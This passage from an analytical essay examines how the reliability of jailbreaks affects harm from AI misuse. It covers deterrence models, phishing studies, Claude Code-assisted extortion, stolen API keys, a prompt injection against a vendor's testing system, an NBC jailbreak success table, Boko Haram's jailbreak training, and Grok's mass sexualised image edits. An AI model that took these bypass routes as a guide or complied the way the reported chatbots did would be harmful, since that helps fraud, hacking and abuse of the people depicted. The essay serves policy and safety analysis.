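p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The person reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and some people will have given up by then.

In an invented example, 100 people each year begin a fraud that takes 120 days without AI and 30 days with an unprotected assistant. The assistant's protections add another 30 days of work. Everyone who puts in the necessary time succeeds, and each fraud costs its victims $1 million. Of the 100, 40 are willing to spend at least 30 days, 10 at least 60 days, and 2 at least 120 days.

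| Situation | Days needed | People who finish | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2 | – |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 10 | $8 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40 | $38 million |

The protections deter 30 of the 40 people who would have finished with an unprotected assistant. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, those 30 people finish after all, and the added harm rises from $8 million to $38 million. A bypass that works once and saves one person an hour would barely change these figures.

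The last step is to keep measuring after release. As the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out, new methods of evasion appear and more people try them. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep testing and let it search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them. The developer also retrains its protections against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated harm is heading above an agreed limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the protections or restrict access to the assistant.

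The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the protections useless, to check whether a one-month response is fast enough. In their example, expected harm took three months to pass the limit because people needed time to complete their attempts, so responding within a month would leave about two months to spare. The researchers stress that one month is an arbitrary choice and would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

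The simulation's weakest assumption is probably that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt one. A jailbreak that anyone can copy could attract people who would never have searched for one. If it brought in five times as many people, the expected harm would eventually be five times as high and would pass the limit sooner, which could eliminate the three-month delay.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of answers per day, three in their example. With daily repairs, a new universal jailbreak would then yield only about three useful answers before it stopped working. But someone who prepared twenty questions in advance might get all the answers in an afternoon. Anthropic leaves the same uncertainty about short interactions open.

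Other choices make the estimate more cautious. The testers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and they may take the easiest requests first, while a real user needs answers in a useful order. But these choices don't correct for bad guesses about how many people will try or how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends on its details.

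The argument also holds only if the protections are switched on, and at Anthropic they were off for some traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anyone misusing that access would not have needed a bypass, however long a red team had taken to find one.

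### Harms that need only one answer

Some harms take only one answer from the model. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models covers child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A single image can do serious and lasting harm to the person it shows, whether the model produced it on the first attempt or the fortieth.

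The account model supports this objection. For a task that needs one answer, a persistent user succeeds 84% of the time with the 5% bypass and 99.9% of the time with the 90% bypass. The gap between the two bypasses is large only when the task needs many answers. Closing the account afterwards does not undo the harm either.

Both arguments for concentrating on universal jailbreaks are weaker when an attacker needs only a little help from the model. Anthropic says its approach offers less protection against threats that require little guidance. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond.

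Reliability still affects how many people get hurt. Most users will not keep trying indefinitely. If 100 people each make one attempt to produce an abusive image, the 90% bypass will produce about 90 images and the 5% bypass about five. As with any task that needs twenty answers, a harasser who wants images of twenty different people has a 98% chance of getting them all on one account with the 90% bypass and a 3% chance with the 5% bypass.

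A low success rate probably means fewer victims, but it does not make the harm to each victim less serious. A company that ignored every bypass it couldn't reproduce reliably would make a worse mistake with abusive images than with a months-long weapons project, because a single abusive image is enough to do the full harm, while the weapons project would need the bypass to work repeatedly.

### Groups that find their own bypasses

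Another objection is that a capable group doesn't need a universal jailbreak because it can find a narrow one for each question. If each search takes ten hours, twenty answers require 200 hours, which five people could complete in a working week. That is little time in a project that lasts for months. The reasoning of Clymer and colleagues implies that the extra work would deter the group only if it took more time than the answers saved.

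A bypass described as narrow can also worry a government. The US government took action in June 2026 over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

Repeated searching does give the company more chances to detect an attacker. If finding each bypass takes 100 failed attempts and one failure in a hundred closes an account, an attacker would lose one account on average while finding a universal jailbreak and twenty while finding twenty narrow ones. A lone novice might give up after the third or fourth closure, but a well-funded group could replace its accounts more easily, so detection would slow it down without necessarily stopping it.

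Experts can also recognise wrong answers, so they lose less when a jailbreak makes the model's output worse. But they may have less to gain from the model. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not substantially help well-resourced teams develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Specialists who tested it found that it was useful for speeding up research but could not consistently come up with original ideas. That judgement does not apply to the stronger models Anthropic has released since.

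Skilled people do seek this kind of help. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five cases in 2026 in which researchers used Claude for biological work that could have contributed to weapons. Anthropic closed accounts and strengthened its protections. Anthropic (2026) says the misuse in its September report did not involve its Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). The report covers only activity Anthropic detected, so it doesn't show how often a capable group succeeds unnoticed.

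In May 2025, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would privately find a highly effective universal jailbreak well before the company and outside testers did. By February 2026, it called a private discovery "plausible", while noting that extensive testing had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks and that most of them seemed to damage the model's answers. Neither assessment directly covers a group that combines many narrow bypasses. The closest case in the 2025 report is an attacker who gets significant help without a universal jailbreak, for instance by asking questions that look harmless. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

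Anthropic recommends a higher standard for models that could help well-resourced teams create new weapons. Under that standard, even a well-staffed group should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. At the time, Anthropic had not extended its strongest classifiers to every use such a team might have for a model. It was unsure whether it should, because blocking those uses could also hold back beneficial medical and biological research.

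## Help with crime: fraud, hacking and weapons

Illegal facilitation is help with committing a crime. A chatbot provides it by writing an email meant to trick people out of their savings, breaking into a company's network, or explaining how to make a bomb. Much of this help also has lawful uses. A bank may want a sample scam email for staff training, and security firms break into their clients' networks with permission.

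A criminal can get this help from a chatbot without a jailbreak. Sometimes the protections are absent, because the company never trained the model to refuse that request or because the criminal runs a downloaded model without any filters around it. In other cases the request looks innocent, such as a request to translate a friendly message, so the protections are unlikely to block it. A crime committed with a chatbot's help is therefore not proof that anyone bypassed its protections, and a user who does bypass them may never act on the answer.

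### Fraud

Fraud depends on volume because most people ignore any given scam. A message that fools one person in 1,000 must reach a million people to catch 1,000 victims. But the fraudster can send everyone the same text, so one successful bypass could supply a whole campaign. A repeatable bypass helps mainly when the fraudster wants a different message for each recipient, which makes the messages harder for spam filters to recognise, or needs help with long conversations with victims.

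In September 2025, Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* described how reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails aimed at older people, then chose the nine that seemed most convincing. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, sent those nine to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the counts behind that figure. Twelve of the 108 volunteers clicked, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 6% to 18%. The researchers sent 268 emails in all, so about 4.5% of the emails succeeded. The security firm Proofpoint found a success rate of 5.8% for millions of test scam emails that its clients sent to their own employees. Employees and retired volunteers are too different for a close comparison, but these figures give no sign that chatbots write unusually persuasive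 scams. An earlier study led by Heiding found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could work as well on university students as emails written by people. The main gain for a fraudster is probably cheaper and faster writing.

The test only simulated fraud. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, the links led to a page explaining the experiment, and nobody took any money. In a real fraud, some people who clicked might have become suspicious before handing over their bank details. But volunteers who knew they were in a study may have been more careful than usual.

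Reuters also found that the chatbots were inconsistent. Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when a reporter made the same request in a new conversation. ChatGPT and Meta AI similarly reversed themselves on another request, which Claude and Gemini refused every time. This looks like ordinary random variation in a model's output, and an occasional refusal does little to stop a fraudster who needs only one good email and can ask again.

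Heiding and Lermen ran a larger test of six models from 2025, using 40 prompts in four groups of ten. Two groups were designed to bypass the models' protections, one asked openly for a scam, and one left out the criminal purpose. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more groups. Ten prompts per group are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and each model received each prompt only once. The test therefore shows that many wordings worked, but not how often any one would work again.

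Some of the emails in the volunteer study needed no bypass. Meta AI wrote one for a request whose stated aim was to scam people out of money. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported that the chatbot had helped with a scam, and the other companies may also have changed their products since.

Real fraudsters seem to use chatbots largely for work that looks innocent. Three people forced to work in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages, practise roles and answer victims' questions. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports on similar use by networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the accounts. The company's evidence shows what these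 users were trying to do, but a chatbot company usually can't see whether a victim later sent money.

A romance scam may take weeks of conversation, so it needs more answers from a chatbot than any other kind of fraud. Nearly all of those answers could be harmless by themselves, so making jailbreaks less reliable would do little to stop such a scam. Account monitoring has a better chance of stopping it, because it can connect hundreds of affectionate messages that one user sends to dozens of people.

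### Hacking

Hacking into a computer system usually takes many steps, and each depends on what the last one revealed. The hacker has to find a weakness, get in, reach the valuable data and copy it out. If a model refuses to help at any point, the hacker must do that step by hand or find another way to get the model's help. A jailbreak that works throughout the operation is therefore much more useful to a hacker than one that produces a single answer.

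Several documented break-ins involved this kind of sustained help. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can run commands as well as write them. In 2025, a criminal used it to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in healthcare, government, emergency services and religion, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

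Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger operations between December 2025 and August 2026. One hacker, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, did nearly all the work. In another case, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14.

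These crimes were completed, and Claude helped with them repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks because Anthropic's accounts focus on the attackers' tools, targets and stolen data rather than on how they got past refusals. Some requests probably looked like a security tester's normal work. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce those models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks, so weaker protections on the models the attackers used may explain part of their success.

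The activist defeated one layer of protection by running the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner. In the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys also weaken the protection that failed attempts normally give, because the account the company closes in response belongs to the victim rather than the attacker.

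Anthropic presents these as its most notable cases and says they are not typical misuse. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. None of the operations depended on a kind of attack that was new to defenders.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic went further in a later report, saying that individuals can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Both companies are describing familiar attacks, but a large enough saving in labour can matter as much as a new technique, because a lone activist who would once have managed one break-in can now attempt dozens.

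Anthropic analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Malware is prohibited output, but producing it doesn't establish that anyone used it on a victim. The sample also excludes anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

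A temporary bypass can cause lasting harm if someone uses it to create software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the sale of AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller needed the model to build the ransomware, but buyers could use it without a chatbot. Blocking the bypass afterwards would not disable the copies already sold.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. AI companies' published cases support a weaker claim. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on Russian-language users who wanted malware. After ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, they asked for coding help one step at a time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. These smaller requests may have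 looked like ordinary programming.

A Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report found a repeatable attack, but it was a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. The criminal got an AI vendor's automated testing system to hand over its API keys, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach it failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may have had a different case in mind, but neither of these two cases shows that Russian criminals had a reliable jailbreak.

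### Weapons

Someone building a weapon may need only a few answers, but those answers have to be correct and fit together. A mistake with explosives can be fatal, whereas a mistake in a scam email loses the sender one reply. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former Boko Haram fighter who told a researcher, "Trial and error can kill you," and "AI gives you accuracy." But a chatbot's answer can sound confident and still be wrong, and a beginner may not notice.

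NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports how often one jailbreak worked on several OpenAI models. Reporters used it to ask about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and got hundreds of prohibited answers.

| OpenAI model | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | 243 of 250 requests (97.2%) |
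| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 requests |

This jailbreak had a high success rate on three of the five models and worked on a wide range of subjects. When NBC News tried it on other companies' products with questions about weapons, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok all declined to answer. GPT-5 also refused all 20 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

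GPT-5's resistance protected ChatGPT's users less than the table suggests. At the time, ChatGPT moved free users who sent more than ten messages in five hours to GPT-5-mini, where the jailbreak worked about half the time. Getting ten prohibited answers would take about 20 attempts on GPT-5-mini and 11 on o4-mini. Nine extra attempts are a small obstacle to someone serious about building a weapon, unless OpenAI notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

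The jailbreak was also fairly durable. OpenAI invited reports of such flaws in August 2025, and NBC News sent in its findings. The jailbreak apparently still worked on several of the models when the article came out in October.

The answers were less useful than the success rates imply. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and would probably not have worked together. This is one expert's opinion of ten answers from one model, and newer models may do better. Still, it suggests a weakness in counting each answer separately, because a model can give many answers that count as successes without producing a workable plan. NBC News tested only what the models would write, and nobody tried to build anything.

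The two oss models are a special case because anyone can download them. The jailbreak defeated their safety training, which was the only protection that came with them. People who run their own copies have no OpenAI account for the company to monitor or close. They can modify the model to weaken its safety training, and OpenAI can't repair copies that people already have. These users therefore avoid many of the usual protections even without a jailbreak.

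Dangerous answers have also reached ordinary users. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities. The report does not link the guides to a completed attack or establish that the users needed a jailbreak. Some users may have been curious, and others may have reached a model that failed to refuse.

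Even when a violent crime follows, the chatbot's part in it may be small. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at school, according to DW. Helping someone write a manifesto is very different from helping them obtain or use a weapon.

### Boko Haram's training

The strongest evidence that a violent group has organised its use of jailbreaks comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published a study in July 2026 of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency whose conflict with the state has killed about 43,000 people. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said both of the group's main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to help design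 explosive devices, repair weapons and plan attacks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Boko Haram as training its members in jailbreaking. The former members' accounts largely support this, but much of the teaching came from outside the group. ADF Magazine reports that foreign trainers from Islamic State gave leaders of one faction laptops, encrypted internet connections and online accounts, and taught members to word requests so that chatbots would not refuse them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that Islamic State has reportedly offered training in jailbreaks since 2023. Boko Haram's leaders limited AI use to trusted, trained operators, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

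This training is indirect evidence that some bypasses were repeatable. A trainer has little reason to teach a method that worked once by luck, and the method must also work for less experienced students. Training can also make a bypass last longer, because people who understand why a request succeeded may be able to adapt when a company blocks the original wording. The former members also reported using multiple accounts, which would have made losing any one of them less disruptive. However, this evidence doesn't establish a success rate, and a group might keep teaching a method that worked only occasionally.

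Some of the help probably required no bypass. When trenches around military bases stopped the fighters' motorcycles, commanders asked AI how to jump them, which could easily pass for a question about motocross. A request for help with an explosive device was much more likely to be refused. The former members' accounts therefore include both jailbreaks and innocent-looking questions, and counting everything the group did with AI would overstate how often it defeated the protections.

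The study relies on what former members remembered and chose to tell. They had already left the group when Juelich interviewed them (in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner), so they can't describe how it uses the newest models. Boko Haram had also been building bombs and attacking bases for years before it had chatbots. The interviews give good reason to believe that its fighters used AI in a real armed campaign, but they can't establish that any particular attack would have failed without it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. That is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the group had obtained such weapons or a chatbot's help in making them.

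## Harassment and sexual images made without consent

A fake nude photograph of a real woman can hurt her as soon as another person sees it, whereas instructions for building a bomb injure nobody until someone follows them. Whoever made the photograph needs no further skill or materials to cause that harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bans AI systems that make such images in the EU, describes the images as "sexual violence and abuse against individuals" and warns of lasting psychological harm.

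Even an unreliable bypass can therefore injure someone, while a reliable one lets a harasser make more images and target more people.

### Counting injuries

Suppose, as in the earlier model of a task that needs twenty answers, that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of closing the user's account. A harasser doesn't need a complete set of twenty. Every attempt has a probability p of producing an image and a probability (1 − p)d of closing the account, where d is the chance that a failure leads to closure. A harasser who carries on until the account closes will make, on average:

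images before closure = p / [(1 − p)d]

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of getting all 20 answers | Average number of images before closure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 900 |
| 50% | 82% | 100 |
| 20% | 46% | 25 |
| 5% | 3% | 5 |
| 1% | about 1 in a million | 1 |

A harasser with the 5% bypass makes about five images, possibly of five different people. The 90% bypass produces about 170 times as many.

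These averages depend on the invented value of d, and few harassers would make 900 images. They also hold only if nobody notices the successes. If each success also had a 1% chance of closing the account, perhaps because a victim complained, the 90% bypass would produce about 90 images instead of 900, while the 5% bypass would still produce about five. Checking a model's output and acting on complaints therefore limits a reliable bypass much more than an unreliable one.

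The number of images is only a rough guide to the harm. Twenty images could show twenty different people or the same person. Others can also copy an image any number of times without using the model again, and blocking the jailbreak doesn't remove those copies.

Threats and hateful messages are different because anyone can type one. For a single message, a bypass gives the user almost no new ability, although the message may still frighten the person who receives it. A chatbot helps more when a harasser wants hundreds of different messages that seem to come from many people, which requires a bypass that keeps working. Removing the messages afterwards is slow. In May 2026, the social media platform X promised Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, that when UK users reported suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts, it would review them within 24 hours on average and at least 85% of them within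 48 hours. X met both targets in the first quarter under these commitments, though Ofcom still has concerns about how effectively it takes the material down. The figures cover all such posts, whether written by people or AI, and even a review within a day may come after the recipient has read the message.

Impersonation does most of its damage when people believe it. A recording in a teacher's cloned voice, insulting her pupils, could make parents lose trust in her within hours. One convincing recording is enough to do this, but a fraudster holding a conversation in someone else's voice needs the jailbreak to keep working throughout. Proof that a recording is fake can undo much of the harm, whereas a sexual image may humiliate the person it shows even if everyone knows it is fake. Labels on AI output are therefore more useful against impersonation than against sexual images. The law firm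 William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that, since 2 December 2026, EU law has required machine-readable marks on the output of generative AI systems, including those that were already on the market.

### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. A news report claimed that someone had made them with Microsoft Designer, an image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft said it had found no evidence of this but strengthened Designer's protections, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*.

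In early December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, found weaknesses in DALL-E 3 that, by his account, let users bypass its protections and make violent and explicit images. He reported them to Microsoft and urged OpenAI to withdraw the model from public use. After the Swift images spread, he wrote to Washington state's attorney general that this was the kind of abuse he had been worried about. GeekWire reports that he also accused Microsoft of impeding an earlier attempt to make the problem public.

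According to TechRound, Microsoft replied that the techniques Jones had reported did not get past its safety filters. Both accounts could be true, because Jones was describing a flaw in OpenAI's model and Microsoft was describing the filters in its own products, which might block an image the model had already generated.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether whoever made the Swift images used a repeatable bypass. Jones's claim implies that his technique worked more than once, but these accounts give no success rate. They also don't establish that the images came from Designer, let alone that their maker used his technique.

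In March 2024 Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, this time complaining, according to Fortune (2024), that the company's image generator made offensive and harmful pictures too easily. That is closer to a complaint about weak protections than a report of a bypass, but the difference hardly matters to the person in the pictures. Millions of people knew who she was, and the images were already circulating when Microsoft changed its protections.

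### Storm-2139

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 provides much better evidence of a repeatable bypass, because it had customers. Its members collected other people's logins from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's service for businesses using OpenAI's models. They then altered what the services would do and sold access to other groups. Claims Journal (2025) reports that buyers also got instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

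In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It later announced, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, that it had amended the complaint to name the main developers of the tools, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Florida and Illinois but did not name them.

The bypass seems to have been reliable and easy to use, since people are unlikely to keep paying for access that works only by luck, and the instructions suggest that buyers didn't need to understand how it worked. Microsoft said the abuse "required deliberate efforts to bypass our safeguards", according to Security Affairs. But the success rate can't be inferred from sales, and part of what the group sold was the stolen logins, which defeated the limits on who could use the service.

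Microsoft withheld the celebrities' names and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to keep the material from spreading further. This protects the victims, since each new viewer can harm them further, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the bypass worked or how many people it harmed.

Microsoft's lawsuit also shows why blocking a bypass may not be enough when someone is selling it. The bypass's developers can look for another method and supply it to the same customers. Microsoft sued the developers to try to stop that supply.

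### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users flooded Grok's X account with requests to edit pictures of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so the same company's products both made and distributed the images.

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted appeared in January 2026. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 9 January. It used AI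 to help classify them and counted 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share, 65%, implies a total of about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute.

The two estimates are closer than they seem, because the New York Times counted only women and chose a cautious figure, while CCDH's 3 million also includes men and children. Newswav reports that CCDH's estimate for women alone was almost two million, over a slightly longer period.

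With a random sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or roughly 30,000 images on an estimate of 3 million. Classification mistakes and the choice of what to call sexualised could affect the estimate much more. CCDH also did not assess whether the people pictured had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the total isn't a count of victims.

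The nonprofit CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children, based on about 100 images in its sample. This is not an official count of child sexual abuse material, which has a legal definition.

Neither estimate gives a success rate, because refused requests leave no images to count. This case has the largest published count of images of the three, but users evidently didn't need a jailbreak. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how a few words and a photograph were enough. The protections were weak or missing, and X had given the feature to ordinary users in a place where everyone could see the results and copy the request.

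X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing real people on 14 January. CCDH's sample ends on 9 January, so its estimate can't show whether the limits worked.

Later checks found gaps in X's changes to Grok. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after 14 January, according to Engadget. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* relays a Politico report that the changes did not cover Grok's built-in assistant. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok kept making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

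A few successful attempts show that a protection still fails, but not how often. The reports about the app and the assistant also suggest that when a company blocks a request in one product but not another, users can switch to the one that still allows it. A success rate for one product would miss this problem. By October 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also restricted the separate app in the UK, where users could no longer use it to view, generate or share pornographic content.

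### The EU's test for providers

The Grok images led directly to a change in EU law. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act did not include a ban on systems that make such images. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both added one in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

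This section covers two kinds of material. The first is realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that synthetic images need not be based on a photograph of a real child. INHOPE is a network of 58 hotlines that removes millions of images and videos of child sexual abuse from the internet each year, including material not made with AI.

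Companies may not sell or release a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make either kind of material. A general-purpose system breaks the ban only if it meets two conditions. The first is that prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The second is that the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such output and correct misuse that the provider has seen or heard about.

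A successful jailbreak is not automatically a breach of the EU law. Under the law's explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. A company would find it hard to demonstrate that its safeguards meet this standard without measuring how often bypasses succeed. According to William Fry, a company relying only on its terms of use would also struggle to show that its protections were adequate.

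Because providers have a duty to correct misuse, a provider that receives a report of a working bypass and does nothing weakens its defence, even if its protections were good when it released the system. Under the recitals, corrections need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system. This matters for downloadable models, which the developer can't repair after release.

The law does not specify what success rate makes an outcome reproducible. A wording that works 90% of the time would presumably qualify. One that works 5% of the time is harder to classify, because it usually fails on a single attempt but will very probably succeed within fifty. A regulator could also ask whether anyone who copies the request can reproduce the output, or only an expert. The most natural purpose of the word is to spare companies from liability for an output that nobody can obtain again. If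 regulators required a high success rate per attempt, they would exempt bypasses that a persistent harasser could easily use. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Grok would probably have failed the test in early January 2026, had the ban applied then. Users needed no technical modification, and the volume shows that they could obtain sexualised images repeatedly. However, many of those images might have been outside the ban. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible and there is no sexually explicit activity. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* gives a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini as an example of Grok's output. That picture would probably be legal under this rule. So the estimate of 3 million sexualised images doesn't show how many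 the ban would have covered.

Microsoft would have had a stronger defence in the Storm-2139 case because the group used stolen logins and altered the services, which may count as significant technical modification. The altered service that the group sold might itself have been illegal, as a system intended for making prohibited images.

The ban also covers organisations and professionals who use an AI system for this purpose, including by circumventing its protections, but it doesn't cover accidental output. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so making a fake nude of a classmate at home, as a teenager might, is a matter for criminal law.

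A company that tests its own protections faces a legal difficulty, because a successful test could produce illegal material. The ban on child sexual abuse material can allow red-teaming where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which treats certain legitimate uses as lawful. How thoroughly a company can measure this failure may therefore depend on the country where it tests.

Breaches of the EU ban can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of enforcement, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites there, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026),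 the digital rights group EDRi argues that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its prohibitions.

### Removing images after publication

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish or threaten to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since May 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The FTC enforces this requirement.

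The Act does not require an AI company to prevent its model from making the images. For a company that supplies only the model, a reliable bypass has the same legal consequences as an unreliable one, because the Act's duties concern publication. A company in X's position has to remove images, but at the rate CCDH estimated for Grok, another 547,000 sexualised images would appear within the 48-hour removal deadline. Victims also have to find an image before they can ask for its removal. The deadline can limit how long one image circulates, but it does little to slow the production of new ones.

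British and EU regulators have investigated X over Grok, mainly under its duties as a platform. Ofcom opened its investigation in January 2026 and has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports. By mid-October it had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If it concludes that X probably did, it will issue a provisional view, to which X can respond before the final decision. Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

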